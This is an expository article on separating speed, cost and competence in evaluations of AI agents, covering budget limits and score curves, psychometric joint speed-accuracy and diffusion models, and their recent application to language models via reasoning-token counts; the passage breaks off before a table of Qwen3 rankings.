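# Separating speed, cost and competence in tests of AI agents

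## What a single score leaves out

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, while an agent can open a file, run a program, read the error message and try a correction, and can continue like this for hours. People use agents to write software, search the web, answer customers and look for security holes. They compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking each one. The result is usually a single score, the percentage of tasks the agent completed.

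An agent's percentage score depends on what the agent can do, but also on how long the tester let it work, how often it could try again and how much computation the tester was willing to pay for. Two agents may both score 60% even though one cost a hundred times as much to run, and the same agent may score 20% or 80% depending on a limit in the test settings.

### Agents, runs and budgets

The software around the model is called the scaffold, or sometimes the harness. It supplies the prompts (the model's instructions), passes the model's requests to the tools, keeps a memory of earlier steps and applies the rules for retrying. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that a test of "an agent" tests the scaffold and the model together. A clumsy scaffold can lower a good model's score, so a low score doesn't show which of them is at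 fault. Whether a system counts as an agent is a matter of degree. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) consider a system more "agentic" if, for instance, it needs less supervision, or if the model rather than a fixed program decides what happens next.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. The same agent can succeed in one run and fail in the next because the model's output is partly random, so careful testers run each task several times.

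Models read and write text in tokens, each about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one, and providers measure use and charge by the token. Token use typically grows faster than the number of steps in a run, because at each step the scaffold sends the model the whole conversation so far, including the early messages it has already read. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, the model reads about 1.3 million tokens over 50 steps and about 5 million over 100 steps, roughly four times as many.

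A budget is the most that an agent may spend on a task, and testers set it in tokens, dollars, seconds or steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes testing software, Inspect, that can enforce any of these limits, and AISI's *Setting Limits*, a page of the software's manual, gives the details. They matter more than one would expect:

- A token limit can cover everything that the model reads and writes, or only what it writes. On a long run the two totals are very different, for the reason just given.
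- A dollar limit applies a price list to the token counts, so the same limit buys more work after a price cut.
- A limit in seconds can run on clock time, or on working time, which leaves out waits for a busy server.
- A step limit counts calls to the model, however long the model "thinks" during each call.

Limits on steps, tokens, time and cost don't convert neatly into one another. An agent that reasons at length before every action does well under a step limit but badly under a deadline. Hardware that runs the same model twice as fast at the same price helps only when the limit is in seconds. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* when they tried to find out what budgets testers typically allow. The published limits were in tokens, turns and clock time, and for some benchmarks the team could only estimate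 the equivalent in tokens from its own runs.

Test runs need limits because, according to AISI's manual, agents get stuck on tasks they have no realistic prospect of finishing, and a single command can hang forever. Limits also control costs. One pass of a leading model through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, costs several hundred dollars according to *EarlyEval* (2026), and benchmarks with longer runs cost thousands. A team may repeat that pass dozens of times while developing an agent. Kapoor and colleagues mention that the makers of SWE-Agent, an early coding agent, capped every run at $4.

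So the limits are reasonable, but the way Inspect scores runs that reach them is a problem. It stops the run and scores whatever the agent has produced by then, which the manual says is "nearly always" marked incorrect. A run that was one small correction away from the right answer counts as zero in the average, the same as a run that was making no progress.

Competence therefore has to be defined as which tasks an agent can complete, and how reliably, under a stated budget and stated rules for checking and retrying. If money and time are unlimited, an agent that can find out whether an answer is right can keep guessing until it succeeds. A program that types random digits will eventually open a four-digit lock, but nobody would call it a competent locksmith. The program and the locksmith differ in how much time and money they need to open the lock, and a test with an unlimited budget ignores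 that difference.

### The score curve

The natural replacement for the single number is a score curve, *s*(*x*), which gives the share of tasks that the agent completes with a budget of *x*. A benchmark result is usually one value of *s*, often printed without the *x*.

A tester can draw the curve in two ways. One is to run the agent separately at each of several budgets, which is expensive. The other is to do one set of long runs and record how much of the budget each run had used when it first reached a correct answer. The score at *x* is then the share of runs that had reached a correct answer by *x*. McFadyen and colleagues use this second, cheaper method. It assumes that an agent with a small budget behaves as it would at the start of a long run, but an agent that knows it has five minutes might plan differently. The resulting curve also can never fall, because a run still counts as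 correct if the agent later abandons its correct answer.

Score curves tend to climb and then flatten into a plateau, where further spending adds almost nothing. If an agent reaches its plateau well within the budget, a single score leaves out little. If the curve is still climbing when the budget runs out, the score is only a lower bound, as AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts it. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a curve drawn against tokens can also appear to plateau because a turn cap or timeout stopped the agent.

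An invented example shows how much the choice of *x* can matter. A large, slow agent and a small, fast one attempt the same benchmark under three different budgets.

| Budget per task | Large, slow agent | Small, fast agent |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 20% | 45% |
| $1 | 60% | 55% |
| $10 | 80% | 56% |

With a budget of ten cents a task, the small agent scores 25 points higher than the large one. At a dollar the large agent leads by 5 points, and at ten dollars by 24. All three results are correct. If scores change linearly with the logarithm of cost between these budgets, the agents tie at about 68 cents, where both score 53%. A tester who chose 50 cents would therefore publish the opposite ranking from one who chose a dollar, and a reader who saw only the percentages could not reconcile the two.

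Some of the large agent's lead at 80% is real competence, because with ten dollars it completes tasks that the small agent doesn't complete at any budget in the table. But a larger budget alone raised the large agent's score from 20% to 80%, with no change to its model or scaffold. If that 80% appears next to a rival's 45% from a ten-cent test, readers will mistake heavy spending for competence.

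An agent can also look more competent than it is when a test has no deadline or allows retries. An agent that succeeds in 30% of its runs at each task will score 83% if it gets five independent tries and the tester counts any success, a measure called pass@5. Kapoor and colleagues list retrying among the "scientifically meaningless methods" that raise accuracy. That may be too harsh when the user can easily tell which tries succeeded, but a user who can't will not get an 83% success rate in practice.

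The 20% misleads in the other direction. In a hundred tasks, the large agent fails 80 at ten cents each, but it can finish 60 of those at ten dollars each. Reading the cut-off runs as incompetence is a mistake that McFadyen and colleagues compare to judging a human expert under severe time pressure. A tight budget also removes the longest tasks first, since they tend to need more tokens, and those are often the tasks that the tester most wanted to know about.

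The small agent looks weak in a ranking that allows ten dollars a task, where it scores 56%. The ranking leaves out that it scores 45% at ten cents a task, more than twice the large agent's score at that price, and that it answers sooner. Someone with a million routine tasks or a customer waiting might choose it for those reasons, but couldn't learn them from the table. Such omissions seem to be common. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026), a paper on choosing models of the right size for agents, cites a survey of agent testing by Yehudai and colleagues, who found that testers rarely measure cost-efficiency under realistic conditions.

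### Who needs which part of the curve

The right budget depends on who is asking and why. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells testers to decide why they are testing before anything else, because the purpose shapes every later choice. The Network, which joins nine countries and the European Union, wrote the advice for tests of models but expects much of it to hold for agents. The draft guidance introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, also begins with the objective.

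A buyer wants to know what a finished task will cost. Kapoor and colleagues call evaluation for this purpose "downstream evaluation" and argue that it should measure dollar cost at current prices, and that stand-ins such as model size mislead. The invented figures show how a buyer could use whole curves. Suppose that every run spends its full budget and that a failure does no harm beyond the wasted money. For 1,000 tasks, the small agent at ten cents per task costs $100 and completes 450. The large agent at a dollar per task costs $900 more and completes 150 more, or $6 for each extra success. Raising the large agent's budget to ten dollars per task costs another $9,000 and completes 200 more, or $45 for each extra success. A buyer who values a finished task at $3 should choose the small agent, and one who values it at $20 should choose the large agent with a one-dollar budget. The ten-dollar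 budget would top a ranking with 80%, but it is worthwhile only for a buyer who values each finished task at more than $45. A buyer with a deadline needs the same kind of curve with time in seconds on the horizontal axis.

A researcher comparing models wants to know whether a change in the training data or the design made the model better, and dollars measure that poorly. Prices fall over time, as Kapoor and colleagues note, and some developers can run models more cheaply simply because the developers are big. Researchers therefore prefer to hold some measure of computation equal and see what difference remains. When two models' curves cross, the better model depends on the budget, so a fair comparison needs matched budgets at several points. Researchers must also decide what else to hold equal. The Network's view is that the marking should always be the same for every model. How far to standardise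 prompts and settings depends on the goal, since testing a model with a prompt that suits it badly reveals little about what it could do with a better one.

A safety evaluator wants to know what a determined and well-funded user could get an agent to do, such as break into a company's network. This requires results from the expensive end of the curve, ideally where it has levelled off, because a low score on a small budget can make an agent look safer than it is. Signatories to the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, recognise that risk assessment should consider the computing resources available while a model is in use. The cheap end of the curve still matters to the evaluator because it shows what somebody with little money could do. AISI observes that as token prices fall, abilities that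 cost too much today may become affordable to ordinary users. If prices dropped tenfold, the large agent in the example would score its 80% for a dollar.

In the talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown argued that single-number benchmarks obscure trends in both capability and safety, and proposed plotting performance against computation instead. But these curves are expensive to measure, and readers of published results often have only one point, perhaps with a record of the time or tokens used. One question is whether statistics can separate speed, cost and competence using such records. Psychometricians, who study the testing of people, have joint speed-accuracy models that estimate an examinee's pace and ability together from answers and response times. Whether these models would work for agents is unknown, partly because an agent, unlike a person, can be given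 five more attempts or a thousand times more thinking. Another question is whether testers' existing practices separate the three quantities or only report them side by side. These practices are publishing spending records, plotting score against cost to find the Pareto frontier (the agents that no other agent beats on both), and comparing agents with human time and pay.

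## How psychometricians model speed and accuracy together

Psychometricians were arguing about speed and competence long before language models existed. If two examinees give the same number of correct answers, but one finishes in twenty minutes and the other needs the full hour, it isn't obvious whether they are equally good. In 1950 the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen dealt with this problem by describing two kinds of test. A pure speed test has an endless supply of items (questions or tasks) that are easy enough for everyone to get right, so people can differ only in pace. A pure power test has a fixed set of items, some of them hard, and no time limit, so only the number of correct answers counts.

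Van der Linden (2009), in *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling*, points out that no test purely measures speed or purely measures power. People make mistakes even on easy items, and a speed test has no sensible way to score a quick wrong answer. A pure power test would need unlimited time. Louis Thurstone defined ability in 1937 as the level of difficulty at which a person would have an even chance of success given infinite time, but an actual test has to stop, just as an agent benchmark stops at a step limit or a timeout. Van der Linden therefore treats every real test as a mixture of speed and power, and wants testers to model both whether each answer was right and how long it took.

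### The response model

An item response model gives the chance that a particular person answers a particular item correctly. A common version is the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp[−*a*(*θ* − *b*)])

Here *θ* is the person's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. The discrimination, *a*, controls how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. If *a* is 1, someone one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance and someone one unit below has a 27% chance. If *a* is 2, the chances are 88% and 12%, so the item distinguishes the two people better. For multiple-choice items, psychometricians often add a third parameter, a minimum chance of success that allows for lucky guesses.

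Because ability and difficulty are separate numbers, a tester can compare people who took different items, which a plain percentage doesn't allow. The model also works when some answers are missing. It assumes that once ability is known, a person's answers to different items are independent, so knowing they got item 3 right doesn't help predict whether they got item 4 right.

The 2PL formula doesn't include time, so two people who give the same answers get the same ability estimate, even if one took three times as long.

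### Adding the clock

The best-known way to include response times comes from van der Linden (2007), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*. It keeps the response model unchanged, adds a separate model of response times, and connects the two only at the population level.

The time model starts from the observation that time and speed are different things. In van der Linden's example, one examinee adds two three-digit numbers in 9 seconds, and another takes 13 seconds over a longer sum that contains the same two numbers and two more. The second examinee took longer but may well have worked faster. Speed is the amount of work divided by the time, so each item needs a parameter for how much work it involves. After taking logarithms, the model is

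ln *T* = *β* − *τ* + *ε*

where *T* is the response time, *β* is the item's time intensity, *τ* is the person's latent speed and *ε* is random noise with a normal distribution. The standard deviation of the noise is 1/*α*, so a large *α*, the precision parameter, means that times on that item are easy to predict. Logarithms suit response times, which can't go below zero and usually have a long tail of slow responses. They also make speed easy to read: a person whose *τ* is higher by 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) takes half as long on every item, in the median.

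Time intensity differs from difficulty. A longer sum takes more time, but a person who can add three-digit numbers will hardly find it harder.

At the population level, the framework treats ability and speed as two traits that vary from person to person and may correlate. It does the same for the difficulty and time intensity of items. Van der Linden collected estimates from several tests.

| Test | Ability and speed of people | Difficulty and time intensity of items |
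|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, US armed forces battery | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| US accountancy examination | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Quantitative section, business school admission test | −0.25 | −0.33 |
| Dutch as a foreign language | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Natural World Assessment Test | −0.65 | not reported |

Harder items usually take longer, with one exception here, but more able people are sometimes faster and sometimes slower. Van der Linden suspects that more able examinees manage their time well, speeding up when the limit is tight and slowing down to use all the time when it is generous. If so, the correlation between ability and speed depends partly on the time limit, and nobody should assume that a correlation found on one test holds on another.

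### What the correlation adds

An assumption called conditional independence keeps the two models separate. Once a person's ability and speed are known, the time spent on an item gives no further information about whether that answer is right. In a 2005 report version of the framework, van der Linden reasoned that if *θ* captures everything about the person that affects correctness, and *τ* everything that affects time, nothing is left to link the answer with the time. The assumption requires people to keep a steady pace. Somebody who rushes the last ten items has a different speed on those items, and probably a different effective ability.

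The assumption is compatible with the correlation between raw answers and raw times, which can arise without any link between the two within a single response. Van der Linden took two college students at random from a large data set and compared their times on the same 15 items. The correlation was 0.89 because some items take everyone longer. Raw times can also be a misleading measure of speed. In the armed forces test, ability and speed were almost unrelated, yet abler examinees spent considerably more time because the computer chose harder items for them, and harder items took longer.

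Response times change the starting estimate of ability, before the answers are taken into account. An examinee of average speed starts at average ability, which is set to zero. If ability and speed correlate at *ρ*, an examinee one standard deviation faster than average starts at *ρ* standard deviations of ability instead, and the variance around that estimate shrinks from 1 to 1 − *ρ*². The answers then move the estimate towards the ability indicated by what the examinee got right.

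Response times usually have a modest effect on the ability estimate. Suppose the answers alone give an estimate with a standard error of 0.5, and the person's speed is known precisely. If the correlation between speed and ability is 0.30, being one standard deviation faster than average raises the ability estimate by about 0.06. If the correlation is −0.65, the same speed lowers it by about 0.20. If the correlation is zero, response times add nothing to the estimate.

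A joint speed-accuracy model may not stop slowness from passing as competence, because it doesn't penalize people for being slow. It adjusts the estimate of a slow person's ability up or down according to how well slow people in that population tend to perform, and the adjustment shrinks as the person answers more questions. The model is mainly useful for providing a separate estimate of speed to report next to ability.

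### Two people and a 60-second limit

For example, two people would each get 80% of a set of similar items right with unlimited time. The slower person's median time is 60 seconds and the quicker person's is 30. The precision parameter is 2, so the standard deviation of log time is 0.5, and about two thirds of the slower person's times fall between 36 and 99 seconds. The tester then limits each item to 60 seconds, and both people work exactly as before.

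The chance of finishing in time is Φ(*α*[ln 60 − ln *m*]), where *m* is the person's median time and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is Φ(0), or 0.50, for the slower person and Φ(1.39), or 0.92, for the quicker one. By conditional independence, answers given in time are right as often as any others, so the tester can multiply each chance by 0.80 to get the chance of a correct answer in time.

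| | Slower person | Quicker person |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without a limit | 80% | 80% |
| Finishes within 60 seconds | 50% | 92% |
| Score if unfinished items count as wrong | 40% | 73% |
| Share correct among finished items | 80% | 80% |

Counting unfinished items as wrong turns a difference purely in speed into a 33-point gap in apparent competence. The tester can instead treat these items as cut off, recording that the person's time on the item exceeded 60 seconds and leaving the answer blank. This lowers the person's estimated speed and affects their estimated ability only through the correlation between speed and ability in the population. The two people then get about the same ability estimate, but one is estimated to be half as fast.

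The tester should not simply delete the unfinished items, because that leaves only the quicker times and makes the slower person look much faster than they are. The slower person's median over finished items is about 43 seconds rather than 60, and the quicker person's is about 28.

Treating items as cut off also relies on assumptions that we can't fully check from the data. One is that the missing answers would have been right as often as the finished ones. Suppose instead that the slower person gets 90% of the answers that take under a minute right and 70% of those that take longer. The untimed score is still 80%, but the share correct among finished items is now 90%, so the cut-off treatment overstates what this person can do. Another assumption is that the person ran out of time. Ulitzsch, in a dissertation on missing answers, used van der Linden's framework to model items that people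 were too slow to reach, and found that some examinees had quit before any time limit, so more time would not have helped them.

According to Tijmstra and Bolsinova's *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off* (2018), the US National Assessment of Educational Progress ignores items that pupils didn't reach, whereas the international PISA and TIMSS surveys count them as wrong when they estimate pupils' abilities. Tijmstra and Bolsinova think that ignoring them is unfair when the time limit is part of the test. Suppose two people with the same abilities both work too slowly. One notices and rushes the second half, making many mistakes, while the other keeps working slowly and doesn't reach the last ten items. If the tester ignores unreached items, the second person gets the higher ability estimate despite disregarding the time limit.

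Their remedy is to define the ability a test should measure as ability at a target speed, roughly the slowest pace at which a person would still be likely to finish. They simulated 5,000 examinees taking 40 items in 20 minutes, with half working too slowly. When slowing down improved accuracy a lot and about 10% of all answers were missing, ignoring the missing answers overstated the slow group's ability by 0.36 standard deviations on average. Counting them as wrong overstated it by only 0.07, but errors in both directions partly cancelled out in that average. For individual slow examinees, the typical error was 0.38, only slightly smaller than the 0.44 from ignoring the missing answers.

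The simulation also treats ability at the target speed as the true ability. The same downward adjustment would be a mistake for a tester who wanted to know what people can do without time pressure. In the 60-second example, the right figure is 40% for an employer who needs answers within a minute and 80% for one who doesn't.

### Ability at a chosen speed

The example assumed that neither person reacts to the time limit, but a real person probably would. If the slower person sped up to a median of 30 seconds, they would finish 92% of the items, but their accuracy might fall. As long as it stayed above 44%, they would score higher than the 40% they get without rushing. The joint model doesn't help predict whether accuracy would stay that high, because it estimates a person's ability only at the speed they chose that day.

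Van der Linden describes each person's ability as a function of speed, *θ*(*τ*), which normally falls as speed rises. An ordinary test measures only one point on this function. The function resembles an agent's score curve, and a benchmark run at a single budget likewise measures only one point on that curve. Two people's functions may cross, as Tijmstra and Bolsinova illustrate with three imaginary examinees whose ranking changes with the pace the test requires.

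The population-level correlation between ability and speed does not measure the speed-accuracy trade-off, because it compares different people rather than one person working at different speeds. Expert typists are both faster and more accurate than beginners, so speed and accuracy go together across typists, but any one typist who speeds up will still make more mistakes. A correlation of 0.30 between people is therefore compatible with a steep trade-off within each person. In van der Linden's view, a tester can find the trade-off only by making the same person speed up or slow down.

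When people change pace of their own accord, they don't always become less accurate as they speed up. Mutak and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Intraindividual Relation of Ability and Speed within a Test*, followed changes in ability and speed during PISA tests and found that the relation between them was not negative for everyone and varied between subjects and countries. A pupil who tires, for instance, may become both slower and less accurate.

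The psychologist Frank Goldhammer has argued that testers should control response time experimentally rather than correct for it afterwards. If everyone has the same time for each item, differences in accuracy can't come from different choices of pace. Goldhammer and Kröhne tried this with 205 high school students in *Controlling individuals' time spent on task in speeded performance measures* (2014). The students had to respond as soon as they heard a signal. Abilities measured under different time limits correlated highly with one another, but only weakly with abilities measured when students chose their own pace.

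A larger study, *Controlling speed in component skills of reading* (Goldhammer, Kroehne and colleagues, 2021), gives a better idea of how much a statistical correction can recover. It tested 888 German students aged about 15 and 16. In one task the students decided whether a string of letters was a word, and in another whether a sentence such as "Snails are fast" was true. They did each task first at their own pace and then with a signal that left 300 milliseconds to respond. The table gives the share of the variation in timed ability that the untimed measures could explain.

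| Predictors from the untimed test | Word task | Sentence task |
|---|---|---|
| Speed alone | 1% | 0% |
| Ability alone | 29% | 37% |
| Ability and speed together | 44% | 52% |

Speed looks useless as a predictor by itself but becomes useful once ability is included, because careful students in this sample were slower and more accurate. This is a success for joint modelling, but untimed ability and speed together still left about half of the variation in timed ability unexplained. Unreliable scores can't account for all of that, since the analysis already allowed for measurement error. Timed measures were also more reliable than untimed ones (0.85 against 0.71 for words, 0.81 against 0.69 for sentences). They were better at predicting reading comprehension, which was the point of the study, and explained 55% of its variation, against 45% for untimed ability and speed combined.

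Response speed is hard to control, though. Even after practice, only 66% of responses in the word task and 58% in the sentence task landed inside the window. *Can Response Speed Be Fixed Experimentally* (2015), Bolsinova and Tijmstra's reply to an earlier paper by Goldhammer, questions whether a time limit makes everyone work at the same speed. Someone who decides early and waits for the signal is working faster than someone who is still thinking when it sounds. Time pressure can also change what a test measures. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, a review with an experiment on abstract reasoning puzzles, lists anxiety, guessing and lower motivation among the possible effects, but notes that many of them remain speculative for intelligence tests.

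Despite these objections, experimental control of speed is still justified, at least for short tasks, because modelling cannot recover a person's performance at a speed nobody observed. Such control is also much easier to apply to software, because a tester can restart an agent with no memory of earlier attempts as often as the budget allows, whereas a person remembers the items.

### How well does conditional independence hold?

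The multiplication in the 60-second example depended on conditional independence. Van der Linden and Cees Glas devised tests of this assumption and applied them to the accountancy examination. With so many examinees, the tests detected statistically significant violations, but they were small. Van der Linden reports that the dependence between answers and times amounted to an average shift of 0.47 seconds, when a typical item took about a minute. Examinees also worked at a nearly constant pace, apart from a warm-up effect of at most 1.3 seconds.

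Other tests have produced clearer patterns. In a low-stakes educational test, Bolsinova and colleagues found in 2017 that relatively fast responses tended to be more accurate on the easier items, and relatively slow responses on the harder ones. In the word task of Goldhammer and colleagues, students who took longer than expected were more likely to judge invented words correctly, but tended to make more mistakes on real words. This makes sense if practised readers recognise real words automatically, so that hesitation suggests difficulty, but have to check invented words deliberately before rejecting them.

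Van der Linden replies to such findings that large violations usually point to a fault in the test, such as poor instructions, fatigue or too tight a limit, and that the tester should redesign the test rather than complicate the model. Bolsinova and colleagues instead put the dependence into the model. In their version, the part of a response time that person and item don't explain can affect both the chance of success and how well the item discriminates. Bacci, Fabbricatore and Iannario (2026) also extend the model, adding the position of each item. They object that current models usually treat changes in a person's speed and ability during a test as leftover noise.

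The simpler framework looks safe enough for estimating ability from completed tests. When Goldhammer and colleagues allowed for the leftover dependence, the correlations among their ability and speed measures barely changed. Redesigning the test is a less convincing solution when words and invented words belong in the same task, because the pattern there seems to come from how people read. A time limit makes even a moderate dependence more serious because it selectively removes slow answers. An agent that gets stuck, runs for an hour and then fails would clearly break the assumption.

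### Diffusion models

The hierarchical framework describes answers and response times but doesn't explain how a person produces them. Diffusion models, which grew out of research on quick decisions and were introduced by Roger Ratcliff in 1978, are meant to explain this. In these models, evidence builds up while a person considers an item, drifting with random variation up towards a "correct" boundary or down towards an "incorrect" one. The person answers when the evidence reaches either boundary.

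In the basic version, the evidence starts at zero and drifts at a constant rate *v*, with boundaries at +*A* and −*A*. With the noise set to one unit, the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + exp[−2*Av*]). Francis Tuerlinckx and Paul De Boeck noticed in 2005 that this formula is the 2PL. The drift rate *v* corresponds to ability minus difficulty, and the distance between the boundaries, 2*A*, corresponds to discrimination.

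Unlike the hierarchical framework, this model contains a trade-off between speed and accuracy. A cautious person sets the boundaries further apart and becomes slower and more accurate. The average decision time is (*A*/*v*) tanh(*Av*). For someone who is right 80% of the time, doubling the distance between the boundaries raises accuracy to 94% but takes 2.9 times as long, and halving it lowers accuracy to 67% in 28% of the time. If the model is right, a tester can estimate drift and caution from one session and predict how the person would do at another speed. But the model may well be wrong, and the prediction depends on it because the tester hasn't observed the person at that other speed.

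Majumdar and Bhaktha (2026), in *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model*, link the two ideas differently. In their model, evidence is pulled towards a resting value, *a*(*θ* − *b*), and fluctuates around it, rather than drifting at a constant rate. In the limit of unlimited time, the probability that the evidence is above zero is exactly the 2PL probability, wherever the evidence started. The ordinary 2PL then describes accuracy with unlimited time, which is close to Thurstone's definition of ability.

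By their formula, if a person who would have an 80% chance of a correct answer under the 2PL instead stops at a boundary, the chance is 67% when the boundaries are at 1.2, 77% when they are at 2 and 89% when they are at 3.7. A 2PL fitted only to answers would not separate how well an item discriminates from how much evidence people gather before they respond. In their simulations, lowering the evidence threshold damaged the ability estimates more than halving the test's length did.

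The model also makes a testable prediction. When a person's ability is above the item's difficulty, early answers should be less accurate than late ones, because random noise can push the evidence to the wrong boundary before the drift has had much effect. When ability is below the difficulty, early answers should be more accurate. The results that Majumdar and Bhaktha review are mixed. One data set shows the predicted pattern among shorter response times and the opposite among longer ones, and the 2017 finding by Bolsinova and colleagues is the opposite of what the model predicts.

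On mathematics answers from PISA 2018, the new model predicted withheld answers nearly as well as the hierarchical framework did. The evidence threshold is a property of the item, and in the PISA version a person's speed only rescales time. The model therefore explains why some items need more time than others, but it doesn't estimate how much accuracy a given pupil would lose by hurrying.

### Rewarding speed in the score

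A tester can tell people how speed will be weighed against accuracy, instead of inferring how they balance the two. Gunter Maris and Han van der Maas proposed a scoring rule for this in 2012. Each item has a deadline. A correct answer adds the time remaining to the score and a wrong answer subtracts it, so the score is called the signed residual time. With a 60-second deadline, a correct answer after 20 seconds adds 40 points, a wrong one after 20 seconds subtracts 40, and a correct answer after 55 seconds adds 5. Someone who guesses at random among four options after one second loses 29.5 points on average.

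The rule implies an item response model. If *d* is the deadline, the overall chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + exp[−*d*(*θ* − *b*)]), which is the 2PL again, with the deadline as the discrimination. For an answer given at time *t*, the chance is 1 / (1 + exp[−2(*d* − *t*)(*θ* − *b*)]). An able person's quickest answers are therefore the most accurate, and answers at the deadline have a 50% chance of being correct. On hard items, slow answers are more accurate. This is the opposite of Majumdar and Bhaktha's prediction, but it agrees with what Bolsinova and colleagues found.

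The model assumes that a fast correct answer shows more ability than a slow one. This makes each response more informative, but it also makes a habitually slow person look less able. *Accounting for individual differences in speed* (Tijmstra and Bolsinova, 2020) therefore extends a simplified version of the model to let people differ in speed as well as ability.

If the two people with the 60-second limit keep their pace and accuracy and score nothing for unfinished items, the rule gives the slower person about 5 points per item and the quicker person about 16, a ratio of three to one. The ratio was less than two to one when unfinished items counted as wrong, and the two scored equally with no limit. The people and their answers are the same in all three cases, but the tester has valued a second differently in each. The tester has to base that value on the purpose of the test, because it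 can't be worked out from response times.

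## Joint models fitted to language models

Van der Linden's framework requires a record of whether each answer was right and how long it took. Testers of language models already record whether answers are right and can easily log response times, but a language model's response time may not mean the same thing as a person's.

### Waiting time and computation

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that response time is weak evidence of ability for most current AI systems. In human testing, response time reflects deliberation and effort. With a language model, it often depends mainly on hardware, network delays and batching (processing several users' requests together). A model could produce the same answer, word for word, in 5 seconds on a quiet server and 20 seconds on a busy one. If a tester fitted van der Linden's time model to those response times, the language model's estimated latent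 speed would be 1.39 lower on the busy server (the natural logarithm of 4). The correlation between speed and ability would then change the ability estimate too.

Some newer systems choose how much to reason before they answer, and for these Jo and Wilson think a kind of response time could become informative again. They propose to model the computation spent, which a tester could measure in reasoning tokens, arithmetic operations or seconds. With letters changed to match the earlier formulas, their model is

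ln *T* = *β* + *φζ* + *γZ* + *ε*

Here *T* is the computation used, *β* is how much computation the item tends to require, and *ζ* is the language model's "deliberation propensity", its general tendency to use computation. The parameter *φ* sets how strongly that tendency shows on a given item. *Z* represents outside influences such as hardware, batch size, server load and text-generation settings, and *γ* represents their effects. A high *ζ* means the model tends to use more computation, so it corresponds to a low latent speed.

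Jo and Wilson did not fit this model. Their experiments compare four other theories of ability, none of which includes time. The term for outside influences would also help only if the tester recorded those influences and they varied for each language model. If a company's model always runs on that company's servers, the tester can't tell from the data whether it deliberates at length or runs on slow hardware. Counting tokens avoids most of this problem, because a busy server delays tokens without adding any. But prompts and settings still affect the count.

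### The Latency-Response Theory model

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, counted tokens. Their model, LaRT for short, describes right answers together with the length of the chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. It has three parts:

P(correct) = Φ(*aθ* + *b*)

ln *T* ~ Normal(*ω* − *φτ*, *λ*)

(*θ*, *τ*) ~ bivariate normal, with means 0, variances 1 and correlation *ρ*

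The first line is an item response model that uses the normal distribution function Φ where the 2PL has a logistic curve, and a high *b* here means an easy question. In the second line, *T* is the number of reasoning tokens, *ω* is the amount of reasoning models usually do on the question, *τ* is latent speed and *λ* is the variance of the noise. The parameter *φ*, which van der Linden's version lacks, allows questions to differ in how well they separate models that use few reasoning tokens from those that use many. The third line connects ability and speed across the population of language models.

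"Speed" in LaRT therefore means brevity. A language model with a high *τ* writes few tokens, but it may still take a long time to write them.

Xu and colleagues proved that the data determine all of these parameters under mild conditions. The main condition is that at least three questions are sensitive to differences in ability and at least three to differences in speed. A tester with enough data can therefore estimate *ρ*, but the proof doesn't show whether *ρ* describes what reasoning does for a model.

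Xu and colleagues ran more than 80 openly available language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on four sets of competition mathematics questions, listed here from easiest to hardest: MATH500 (500 questions), AMC23 (40), AIME24 (30) and AIME25 (30). Each language model answered with two prompts, one of which included a worked example. After the researchers removed entries with no correct answers, 138 remained. They capped the reasoning at 10,240 tokens, about ten times the length of a long human solution in the MATH data.

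The correlation between ability and speed was strongly negative on all four sets. Language models that answered better also reasoned at greater length, and the correlation grew stronger as the questions got harder. In people, van der Linden found both positive and negative correlations.

A strong correlation makes reasoning length useful for estimating ability. Xu and colleagues give the precision of the ability estimate, for a long test, as

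1/(1 − *ρ*²) + the information from the answers

With no correlation, the first term is 1, and with *ρ* = −0.8, the value used in most simulations, it is 2.78. This gain of 1.78 does not depend on the number of questions. A question of exactly the right difficulty, with *a* = 0.75, contributes about 0.36, so knowing a model's typical reasoning length is worth about five such questions. That is a large addition to a 30-question test like AIME25 but a very small one to a 500-question test. In the simulations, LaRT's advantage over an accuracy-only model shrank as the test grew from 20 to 200 questions.

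### Prediction, stability and rankings

To test prediction on real data, Xu and colleagues pooled the three smaller sets into 100 questions. They estimated the question parameters from 100 randomly chosen entries. They then estimated the ability of each of the other 28 entries from four fifths of the questions and predicted its answers to the rest. The mean absolute error was 0.183 for LaRT and 0.269 for the accuracy-only model. LaRT had the lower error in all five rounds, by margins that ranged from 0.013 to 0.156.

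The improvement is probably real, but mean absolute error isn't a good way to measure it because it rewards overconfidence. If a language model has a 70% chance of answering correctly, predicting 0.7 gives an average error of 0.42, while predicting 1 gives an average error of 0.30. Some of LaRT's advantage could therefore come from more extreme predictions. Squared error doesn't have this flaw.

Another test split MATH500 into five subsets of 100 questions and estimated every entry's ability separately on each. The variance across the five estimates, summed over the 138 entries, was 2.01 for LaRT and 2.34 for the accuracy-only model. The typical spread per entry was therefore about 0.12 for LaRT and 0.13 for the accuracy-only model. Xu and colleagues treat the lower variance as a sign of better validity, but it could simply reflect consistent answer length. If a language model consistently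 gives long answers, any score that includes length will be more repeatable, even if length is unrelated to competence.

The rankings show how length enters the ability estimate. The table gives three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on AIME25, with their order among themselves.

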